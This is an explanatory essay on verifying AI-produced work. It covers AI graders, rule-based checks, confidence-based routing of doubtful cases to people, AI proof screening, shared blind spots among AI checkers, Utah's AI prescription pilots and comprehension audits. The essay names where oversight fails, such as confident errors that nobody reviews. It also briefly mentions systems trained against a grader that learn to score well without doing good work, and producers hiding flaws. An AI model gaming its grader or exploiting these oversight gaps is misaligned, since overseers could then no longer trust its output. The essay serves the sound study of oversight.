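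Having an AI model clarify the grading criteria may not make AI graders agree more with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI models grade news summaries, medical conversations and general chats, then had one of the five rewrite the criteria on which the models disagreed most. On the news summaries, the models then agreed more with each other, but not detectably more with human experts. On the medical conversations and general chats, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The models seem to have converged on a reading of the news summary criteria that was no closer to the experts' reading. Clarifying a criterion probably requires someone who knows what its author meant. *Xpertbench* (2026) takes a step in that direction by showing its AI grader examples of experts' gradings.

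Better graders may not help much either when the experts disagree. Han and Kim's five models included Claude Opus 5.5, which is far more capable than GPT-4.1. The models' combined verdict still scored at most 0.69 against the majority view of HealthBench's physicians, though this is a slightly different measure from the 0.707 above.

Experts can also get the standard wrong. *Position* (2026) reports that medical guidelines contradict 28 of the 1,135 criteria in a related set, HealthBench Professional. And a system trained against a grader may learn to score well instead of doing good work.

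Starace and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 were good at summarizing papers but struggled to write reliable lists of criteria. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) had a model write criteria for each of many thousands of web tasks, such as booking a table, and combined the score with two other AI checks. The combination agreed with people 83.3% of the time. It passed 16.7% of the failed attempts and rejected 18.4% of the successful ones. That was good enough for producing training data at about $1 a task, but a health service deciding whether to buy a drug would want far fewer missed errors.

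### Rewriting a vague criterion for the memo

A vague criterion leaves most of the judgment to the checker. Ball asked five people to assess 500 AI outputs. When the question was "Is this good medical advice?", their agreement on the usual scale was 0.42. Agreement rose to 0.73 when they were asked whether the advice recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons a patient should not take them. It reached 0.98 when they ran a program that applied written rules and reported the program's result.

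These figures come from the developer of a method for writing such programs. The last figure is unsurprising because the program made the decision. The second question is also narrower than the first, because advice can be limited to approved drugs, include every warning, and still recommend the wrong drug.

The same thing happens with the heart-failure memo. Suppose the health service starts with the criterion "The evidence supports the recommendation." A cardiologist could replace it with three yes-or-no items that a clerk or a small model can apply:

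| Item | Error it catches | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the memo compare the drugs on hospital stays, using a trial that followed patients for at least a year? | Ranking the drugs by a blood marker after twelve weeks | A memo can report hospital stays and still base its recommendation on the marker. The item also rejects a memo that sensibly uses a marker because no long trial exists. |
| Does the memo discuss every trial on the attached list? | The missing sixth trial | The item cannot catch the omission of a trial that the cardiologist did not know about, and it ignores how much weight each trial deserves. |
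| For every claim that one drug is safer, does the cited trial report a statistically significant difference in that drug's favor? | Citation 23 | The difference may be too small to matter to patients. The item also rejects claims that hold only when several trials are pooled. |

The items catch all three errors that involve the evidence, and a spreadsheet catches the wrong total. But the second item saves less work than it seems to, because compiling the list requires doing much of the literature search.

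A memo could also pass all three items and still recommend B when the trials favor A. The cardiologist could add a fourth item: "Does the memo recommend the drug with fewer hospital stays?" That would catch the mistake, but it would also reject a memo that recommended a drug with slightly more hospital stays and far fewer dangerous side effects. Somebody has to weigh hospital stays against side effects, and the cardiologist can do that in advance only for the trade-offs they foresee.

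### Turning repeated findings into rules

Experts don't have to foresee every fault when they first write the standard, because a reviewer who keeps finding the same fault can add a rule to catch it from then on.

Afoud and Wu recommend having experts write the standard and others apply it, based on a small pilot with an AI agent that answered questions by searching documents. Several automatic checks examined each answer, for example to confirm that it was not empty and was the right type, and an AI judge could then examine any answer that passed. In one case the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. The automatic checks missed it, but the judge caught it. A rule against such placeholders then took three lines of code.

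They advise running an AI judge while building a system and writing an automatic check for each kind of error it repeatedly finds. The judge can then be used mainly for faults of meaning, such as evidence about the wrong person, which they think rules cannot capture.

In the pilot, automatic checks produced eight of the nine corrections at no extra cost. But the pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, and the judge was the same small model that produced the answers. A stronger judge might have caught more.

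Afoud and Wu may be too pessimistic about faults of meaning. Suppose a cardiologist has rejected three memos because each relied on a poor blood marker. The cardiologist could write a list of markers that are acceptable stand-ins for hospital stays, and a rule to send back any memo that uses another. Writing the list takes a cardiologist's judgment, but checking a marker against it is mechanical because the cardiologist has already made that judgment.

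It is unclear how many criteria can become rules. Han and Kim had a model try to assign each of 75 criteria to one of four simple programs, which looked for repetition, cut-off endings, stray formatting and overlap with the source text. None fitted. This suggests that crude text checks cover little of what people want from a summary or a conversation, but four programs are too few to show that no program could check these criteria.

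Rules also go out of date. If a new trial shows that a marker on the cardiologist's list does not predict hospital stays, the clerk will keep approving memos that use it until somebody who understands the trial updates the list.

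## The case for letting machines screen and people take the doubtful cases

The third view is that checking should be divided case by case. A machine checks everything, and people take only the cases in which it is likely to be wrong. The machine might settle whether a cited trial supports one claim in the heart-failure memo, while a person settles the same question for another claim. A list of acceptable blood markers, by contrast, settles one kind of question for every memo.

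The argument for having machines screen and people take the doubtful cases gets stronger as AI checkers improve. If a model is more accurate on average than the available people, assigning them every check of a given kind makes the results worse. People can still improve the results if the model gives a usable sign of when it is likely to be wrong and they are more accurate than the model in those cases.

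### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. The study took the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as the truth about whether each sentence was accurate.

The AI checker was a Gemini model with extra training. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, picked out quotations, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict from the rest, which averaged 33 runs. They defined the checker's *confidence* as the share of these remaining runs that agreed with the majority. If 20 of 33 runs returned "accurate", that was the verdict, with a confidence of 61%.

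The people were 475 paid online participants screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%.

In 280 sentences, the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences, while the majority verdict of the people was right about 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, which was more accurate than using either alone. This combination was even more accurate in a later round, when people could see the evidence the AI had found.

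| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy | Errors in the 280 doubtful sentences | Errors in the other 1,638 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 111 | 125 | 236 |
| People alone | 80.6% | 80 | 292 | 372 |
| AI, with people taking the 280 | 89.3% | 80 | 125 | 205 |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 43 | 125 | 168 |

The error counts follow from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

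Confidence was useful for finding errors, since the doubtful sentences made up 15% of the set but contained 47% of the AI's errors. But no person saw the other 125 errors, which made up about three quarters of the errors left in the best arrangement. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%.

Sending more sentences to the same people would not have fixed this. They made more than twice as many errors as the AI on the 1,638 sentences, and combining their answers with the AI's stopped beating the AI alone once the confidence threshold rose above about 74%. Finding the 125 errors would require better checkers, such as the trained fact-checkers who supplied the true answers, and they would have to read about 13 sentences for every error.

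The 280 sentences also required about 1,500 separate human judgments, because each sentence received five or six ratings.

Two limitations make the exact figures less reliable. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold and measured its accuracy on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The answers also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the checker is now an old model. A current one would probably leave fewer cases in which untrained participants do better.

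### Which forms of help mislead people

When an AI passes a doubtful case to a person, it can also pass along the evidence it found and the verdict it reached. This may save the person from repeating its work, but it can also cause *over-reliance*, in which a person accepts a wrong verdict because an AI gave it.

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. These were the results for three of the groups on the 280 doubtful sentences:

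| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is not a published figure, but it follows from the others in its row.)

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain over no help was small enough to be due to chance. Adding a confidence score did not prevent the harm. An overall verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance, but less. The verdict alone lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but chance could explain the drop.

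Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. This may be because people had to draw their own conclusions, or because the quotations were often sound even when the AI's verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences only by the final verdict, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

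People seem to have ignored some kinds of help. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference. Neither did a debate format, in which people read one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate format contained twice as much text as any other, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

Warnings and money did little to prevent over-reliance. The display included several warnings that the AI could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

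The benefit of showing evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing participants everything, including the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

The 91.3% in the first table is harder to interpret because participants from earlier rounds could join the round with evidence, so practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3%. In the later round, where groups with and without help worked at the same time, the combination of AI and people reached 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with everything on display. Dividing the work still produced a gain, but evidence added only 0.2 percentage points.

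### Letting the machine reject but never accept

In the DeepMind arrangement, nobody checks the work that the machine confidently accepts. That is risky if most of the work is faulty, as it often is when AI systems produce many attempts at a hard mathematical problem. Nie and colleagues therefore use the machine only to reject work, and experts read everything that remains.

Their system, OSVerify, rests on the idea that judging a particular objection is easier than finding one. It works in four stages:

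1. A model splits a proof in two, and splits the halves again where that makes sense.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists possible errors. It always has the complete proof in view, because a step can look wrong out of context.
3. A second role, the validator, takes each proposed error in turn. It judges whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times per error.
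4. The system rejects the proof if, for any one error, enough of the 16 judgments call it serious.

To limit false alarms, Nie and colleagues set the number of judgments that counts as "enough" so that the system rejects at most a chosen share of sound proofs, such as 5%.

The study deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the checker. On research-level problems, one of these models was much better at telling serious errors from spurious or minor ones than at telling faulty proofs from sound ones. When given one of each, it ranked the pair correctly about 90% of the time for errors and 68% for proofs.

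How much the screen helps an expert follows from Nie and colleagues' formula for the number of candidates the expert reads per sound one. If 5% of candidates are sound and the screen rejects 5% of those, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − r), where r is the share of faulty candidates that the screen rejects. The table assumes 1,000 candidates, 50 of them sound, and uses the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

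| Screen | Faulty candidates rejected | Candidates the expert reads | Read per sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 16 votes by one model on the whole proof | 38.4% | 633 | 13 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 329 | 7 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 146 | 3 |

In each of the last three rows, the screen also discards two or three of the 50 sound proofs. This matters little if another candidate proves the same result, but a lot if the discarded proof was the only one.

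Screening saves the expert less reading on harder problems. On research-level mathematics, the three screens rejected 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3% of faulty proofs, so under the same assumptions the expert would read about 14, 9 and 9 candidate proofs for each sound one.

As in the DeepMind study, the main results use thresholds chosen on the test problems. Nie and colleagues also tried a more realistic procedure on the Putnam problems. They chose the threshold using 100 other sound solutions, then applied it to new solutions. OSVerify without the trained validator rejected 45 of 58 faulty proofs and 2 of 50 sound ones, which is close to the main result. But two false alarms in 50 is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is within the 5% limit, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

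Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, and it found mathematical mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. Correcting them did not change the papers' main conclusions.

These successes are evidence that the system finds errors, but they don't show how many it misses. Not knowing this is less of a problem here than in the DeepMind arrangement because an expert still reads every proof the system passes. The expert has to check those proofs properly, though, and may be tempted not to because they passed the screen.

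### Why AI checkers share blind spots

Having a second AI model check the first one's verdicts may be an inexpensive way to find the 125 errors that no person saw. How well it works depends on whether the two models are wrong about the same items.

Suppose a checker misses an error 20% of the time. Three such checkers with independent mistakes would all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Now suppose the three are copies of one model that cannot detect 10% of errors, perhaps because the same false claim appears throughout its training data. If each copy also independently misses one in nine of the remaining errors, a single copy misses 20% in total. All three would miss just over 10%, and adding a hundred more copies would not bring the figure below 10%.

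The results in Nie and colleagues look more like the second case. When they raised the number of votes on whole proofs from 16 to 64, the share of faulty Putnam proofs rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7%, and the share for research-level problems stayed at 35.6%. More votes give a better estimate of the model's usual conclusion, but that conclusion may be wrong.

Splitting the job into proposing and validating errors helps because it makes the model look in more places, but it doesn't remove the model's blind spots. On a third set of problems, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of faulty proofs whether the limit on false alarms was 5% or 10%. Nie and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement to the proposing stage, since the validator can't confirm a real error that the model never listed.

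A confidence score based on repeated runs has the same weakness, because it measures only how consistently the model reaches a verdict. If the model has learned something false and gives the same wrong verdict in all 50 runs, the score is 100% and no person checks the sentence. In the DeepMind study, Gemini models wrote and checked the sentences, so some errors in both steps may have come from the same training data. The web searches should have corrected some of these errors, but it is unknown how many of the 125 remained for this reason.

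People were less accurate than the AI overall in that study, but they were still useful because they made some of their mistakes on different sentences. As the AI's confidence dropped, its accuracy fell faster than theirs.

The heart-failure memo shows where shared blind spots could do the most damage. An AI checker that opened the trial behind citation 23 would probably catch the mistake, or at least give inconsistent verdicts from run to run, which would send the claim to a person. But if the checker searches as the writer did, it will not find the missing sixth trial, which is listed under an old laboratory code. The memo makes no claim about that trial, so there would be no inconsistent verdicts to alert a person. And if both models learned from papers that treat the blood marker as a good stand-in for hospital stays, the checker may approve the choice of marker every time.

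Checking output with a model from another company should help, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the benefit is hard to predict. Nie and colleagues describe a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. A draft had gone through 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, which come from different companies. OSVerify then found a mistake that both models and the human readers had missed. Changing how a checker searches for mistakes may matter as much as changing the model.

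A checker that is not a language model is more independent. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, had a small model read engineering requirements and propose which sensor reading a machine should use and which direction counts as positive. A program with fixed rules released a proposal only if the requirement's text supported both choices. On 22 tasks with no valid answer, the model still proposed an answer 21 times, and the program rejected all 21.

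When the requirement left something out, the program could prompt the user for it but could not check whether the reply was true. In tests with wrong replies, it released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 cases.

### Utah's shrinking review of AI prescriptions

A machine doesn't flag the mistakes it makes confidently, so someone has to check a sample of the cases it handles alone. The plan for a medical pilot in Utah includes such a check. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

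The company has already removed many difficult cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne, cannot prescribe pills, and has to choose from treatments approved in advance. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

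- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a physician.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the last stage as a weekly review of a sample. At that stage, most patients' prescriptions will go out without a physician ever reading them. Each new stage can begin only if physicians have agreed with at least 95% of the prescriptions, no patient has suffered a serious adverse event, and the state has approved the move in writing.

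An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from the company Doctronic to handle renewals of existing prescriptions. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals at first, and with 97% after a second physician's review, so about two thirds of the apparent errors may have been matters on which physicians differ. Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate. Out of 100 requests, that makes about two disputed renewals and nine unnecessary referrals.

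The division looks sensible, but the evidence is weak. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were the company's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a status report from about three months into the pilot that mentions no serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request at that point.

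Physicians' agreement with an AI system may also overstate its accuracy. A physician who reviews the system's prescription can see its verdict, and this kind of display caused over-reliance in the DeepMind study. The effect may be weaker here because physicians know far more about acne than those participants knew about the sentences they rated. A better test would have the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

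If reviewers catch every error, though, and find none in a random sample of *n* cases, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, as with spot checks. That limit is about 3% for 100 cases, 1% for 300, and 0.6% for 500.

İşcan gives a small example of why the upper limit on the error rate matters more than a count of zero errors. The sensor program made no false releases in 83, which put the upper limit at 3.5%. It then made one in 146 later releases, well within that limit.

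Suppose the system in the Utah pilot eventually writes 1,000 acne prescriptions a month and physicians review 100 of them. If they find no errors in a month, they can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in a year of 1,200 reviews, that limit falls to 0.25%, which still allows for 30 errors among the year's 12,000 prescriptions. If reviewers catch only half the errors in the prescriptions they check, the limit doubles.

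Checking a 10% sample may be good enough for mild acne, where most mistakes mean an ineffective cream and patients can message a physician at any time. Side effects will also bring many of the worst cases to a physician's attention without sampling. The sample is mainly for mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as treating a different skin condition as acne, and each of those has a 90% chance of being left out.

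A clean record also applies only to the system and patients it came from. If Nolla Health changed the underlying model or started treating severe acne, physicians would need to go back to reading every case for a while.

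## The case for keeping judgment with experts

The fourth view is that delegated checkers should do the mechanical checks and experts should keep the judgment checks. Its defenders can accept much of the evidence for the other three views. A clerk with good instructions catches the error behind citation 23, but somebody who knew the field had to write those instructions. On this view, people without that knowledge can't choose the right checks or tell when they have chosen the wrong ones.

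Experts may also be unable to write down everything a checker would need. *Position* points out that doctors record their diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected, and cites estimates that organizations document only 5 to 20% of what they know. Even when a checker can look up what a trial found, there is often no written guidance on how much weight the trial deserves.

### The client who cannot tell good work from bad

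Wentworth (2023) makes the most thorough version of this argument in *Warmup*. He considers whether people could delegate alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend) to AI systems themselves. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

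Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic because it assumes the client has found a real expert. Somebody who knows nothing about a subject is about as likely to hire a confident fool, or a competent person who is happy to hide problems, as a real expert. Hiring a second person to check the first doesn't help much, since the client has to choose that person too. Worse, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and people usually improve a bad arrangement by seeing what failed and fixing it.

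Suppose the manager who ordered the heart-failure memo knows no cardiology but has heard that AI systems invent sources, and so orders a check of the citations. The check finds a problem with citation 23, which the AI system corrects. The memo now looks more trustworthy, although it still ranks the drugs by a blood marker. If the manager asks two advisers whether the marker is suitable, they may disagree, and the manager can't tell which of them is right. The health service buys drug B, and some patients end up in hospital. Heart-failure patients often do, so the manager has no reason to suspect that drug A would have kept more of them out.

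Better software could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by asking the manager which outcome matters before producing a memo. But the designer would have to know that this mistake is common, so designing the software takes expertise too. Wentworth would prefer that clients learn more about the subject themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. A manager who has spent an afternoon reading about blood markers still couldn't judge this marker, but might know to ask about it.

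### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop iterated amplification, thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. It is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a computer chip than to build one. If he is right, people can supervise much work they could not do themselves.

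In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers this the main source of his disagreements with Christiano about AI. He expects that research into his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator would usually reveal a flaw he would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know to look for them. Similarly, if a contractor sends him a large piece of code, writing an exact description of what it should do, so that a program can check it, may take as much work as writing the code.

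Part of the dispute is about what "easier" means. Wentworth suspects that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, but Christiano's argument needs only the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing. A keyboard with hidden flaws may still be far better than one its owner could have built. The weaker claim justifies a lot of delegation when a moderately good result is enough, but less when one overlooked flaw could be disastrous or when the producer is trying to hide flaws. Even without deception, an error can go unnoticed for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

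Which checks need experts also varies by field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, so they should be fairly good at evaluating alignment research that resembles it. Research is harder to evaluate when neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* describes the worry that such research will resemble the debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, over how suddenly AI would advance. Both made reasonable points, and in 2021 many listeners could not tell who was right.

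In the heart-failure memo, Christiano's claim holds for some checks and not for others:

| Check | Easier than producing that part of the memo? | Can the manager do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the total number of patients right? | Slightly | Yes |
| Does the trial support citation 23? | Yes, since the checker doesn't have to find the trial | With an expert's instructions |
| Is any trial missing? | Not much, since it takes another search | No |
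| Can the blood marker stand in for hospital stays? | Yes, for a cardiologist | No |

The two positions differ on the last row. A cardiologist can question the marker in minutes, far less time than it would take to write the memo, but the manager still couldn't raise that question.

### Commissioning work whose success is visible

Non-experts often commission work that they could neither do nor check step by step. President Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but anybody could see whether astronauts had landed and come home. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a visitor can quickly tell whether it works. A client can therefore hand over a task without understanding it, as long as they can describe the result in advance and recognize it on delivery, and somebody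 can achieve it. Paying only for the result also reduces the need to choose the right expert.

This is a good reply to the claim that ignorant clients can never delegate, but some qualities of a product are easier to see than others. A visitor to a website can see that the photographs load, but not that a security hole exposes everyone's messages. Wentworth accepts that outsourcing often succeeds, and thinks this is largely because clients buy fairly standard products that other experts check. For instance, patients can mistake a placebo for an effective treatment, but other doctors have some idea of what works.

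For the heart-failure memo, the visible result is fewer hospital stays, which the manager can count only after buying the drug. Even then, a count for drug B alone doesn't show what would have happened on drug A. The health service could give each drug to half its patients and compare them. If 30% of patients on B and 27% of those on A would go into hospital within a year, the service would need about 3,500 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would also need somebody who knows to assign the drugs at random, because otherwise one drug might go to sicker patients. The manager could act on the result without understanding blood markers, but an expert would have had to design the test.

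### Knowing when to stop checking

In an article that the Kansas Press Association republished, Karen Feigh writes that people who are creating something generally know when it is finished, or at least good enough for the task. It is less obvious when a check is finished. If a checker has spent an hour on a memo and found no errors, the memo may be sound, or the checker may have been looking in the wrong places.

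People also have reasons to stop checking too early. Someone who finds an error has to correct it and check again, and research that Feigh cites found that people are less likely to correct a mistake the more work the correction takes. A check that finds no error can feel like wasted time, so people may become less vigilant when a system usually performs well.

A clerk with a written list can stop checking at the last item, but finishing the list doesn't show that it covered everything important. The conference organizer in Zhang and colleagues' example could stop with a known chance of error only because the list of requirements was complete, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a medical memo can mislead. A cardiologist who has seen many such memos can at least say which common faults nobody has looked for yet.

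That is an argument for having an expert decide how much checking is enough, which takes much less time than doing all the checking. Experts can misjudge this too, since the cardiologist doesn't know whether another trial exists under another old name.

### Answering for the work

If drug B turns out badly, somebody will have to explain why the health service bought it. The AI system can't be fined, dismissed or struck off a medical register. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical regulators, adopted a policy in 2024 that makes physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. Under the policy, physicians must justify their decisions even if they can't explain how a system reached its recommendation.

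Holding people responsible for systems they don't understand can be unfair as well as useless. Feigh describes a problem that the engineer David Woods identified in 1985, in which an automated system has the practical authority while a person keeps the responsibility. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a related situation, in which a person has to answer for a system they can't understand or control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash.

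Accountability seems to make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But accountability can't give people knowledge they lack. A manager who will lose their job over a bad purchase may reread the memo five times and still not question the marker.

The expert responsible for the memo can delegate some of the checks. A cardiologist who signs it can use a spreadsheet to check the patient numbers and have a clerk check the citations, but should be able to explain why the evidence favors one drug and what would change that conclusion.

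### How comprehension audits would work

An organization can also gradually stop understanding its own work as people approve more and more output they haven't followed. Feigh cites a review of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read.

Bodkin and colleagues are concerned about this happening at AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they argue that the volume could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In public AI projects from 224 organizations, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. This is only a rough sign of declining attention, and about 80% of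 the changes without traces of AI use still had a human review, the same share as before.

The paper, published in October 2026, proposes *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it:

1. Independent auditors with expert qualifications follow a company's research and choose a piece of work to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how a model trains. They choose some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as very little human review.
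2. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The meeting resembles the oral defense of a thesis and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The researchers explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they got their results. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyze it or answer questions.
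4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one of the researchers has to show that they understood it when the team approved the work.
5. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors have confirmed that the team has filled the gap. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

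Researchers can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company is not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, because that could lead them to hide gaps.

How deeply the team must understand the work depends on the subject. The team must understand the design, code and research process thoroughly, and be familiar with the results and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows, because nobody could meet that requirement.

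Random sampling is better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is the purpose of these audits, than at finding one bad citation. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the auditors would have to rely more on warning signs.

No AI company has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. Because the auditors have to be experts, the audits use up some of the scarce time that delegation is supposed to save.

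An audit also tests whether people understand their work, which is different from whether the work is right. An auditor could ask the analyst who approved the heart-failure memo why a change in a blood marker after twelve weeks should predict hospital stays over years. An analyst who had never considered the question would fail, which would stop the memo. But an analyst who had read the same papers the AI system drew on, which overstated their findings, might answer fluently and pass even if the memo was wrong.

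### Experts miss errors too

Keeping judgment with experts only helps if they notice errors, and the evidence from medicine is discouraging. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical text written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They caught 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. As a group, they did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

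If three such clinicians read the same text and their mistakes were independent, they would together catch only about 40% of the false statements (1 − 0.842³). The cases were simulated, though, and more experienced doctors might do better.

The other study was a randomized trial in *NEJM AI* from April 2026 of physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who saw error-prone AI recommendations were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. Neither the training nor access to standard medical resources removed the bias toward the AI's answers. Over-reliance therefore affected trained physicians as well as the untrained participants in the DeepMind study. Outside medicine, peer reviewers also miss many errors in research papers.

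These results count against relying on an expert's signature as the only safeguard. They don't show that non-experts would do better, since, as Ashoo describes them, neither study compared experts with non-experts. The first study may support dividing the work, because a clerk or a program could catch some false statements in medical text by looking them up, which would leave the clinician more time for the rest.

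There is much less evidence on the checks that the fourth view reserves for experts. Ashoo notes that few studies have measured how well physicians spot a wrong conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate. To spot one, a physician might have to read the cited studies, weigh them and reach an independent conclusion, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

### When each expert can only rule things out

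Experts also know only their own fields. A difficult question may need a cardiologist, a statistician and a programmer, none of whom can say whether the whole answer is right. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking experts which answers they can rule out. A cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient can often still say that it isn't the heart. With enough of these partial answers, evaluators can estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody could have answered all the questions.

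Suppose an AI system attributes each patient's chest pain to the heart, the lungs, the stomach or the muscles, and exactly one of these is correct. A hospital has a specialist for each. For every patient, it picks one specialist at random and asks whether the cause lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the hospital knows the correct answer, and if not, it has ruled out one wrong answer.

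Now take only the patients for whom the specialist said no. Let K be the number of options, A the share of the AI's answers that are right, and r the share that the specialists rule out. A right answer is never ruled out. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and because the hospital chose the specialist at random, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The chance that it was the AI's choice is therefore 1/(K − 1), so

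r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With 1,000 patients and four options, about 250 specialists will say yes and 750 will say no. If 60 of those 750 (8%) rule out the AI's answer, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%. The specialists caught those 60 wrong answers directly, and the formula implies about 120 more among the 750 patients.

Partial answers give a less precise estimate than full ones. The margin of error on that 76% is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if the hospital knew the correct answer for all 750 patients. Including the 250 patients with a known cause reduces the margin to about 4. The number of partial answers needed to match the precision of one full answer rises quickly with the number of options, from 3.6 at 76% accuracy with four options to 71 at 20% accuracy with 16 options.

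Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard question sets. On one broad set of exam questions, estimates from 300 partial answers averaged 77.0% over three runs, close to the 78.0% from the full answers, but individual runs varied widely. The partial answers came from a program with access to the correct answers, so the tests don't show how real specialists would perform.

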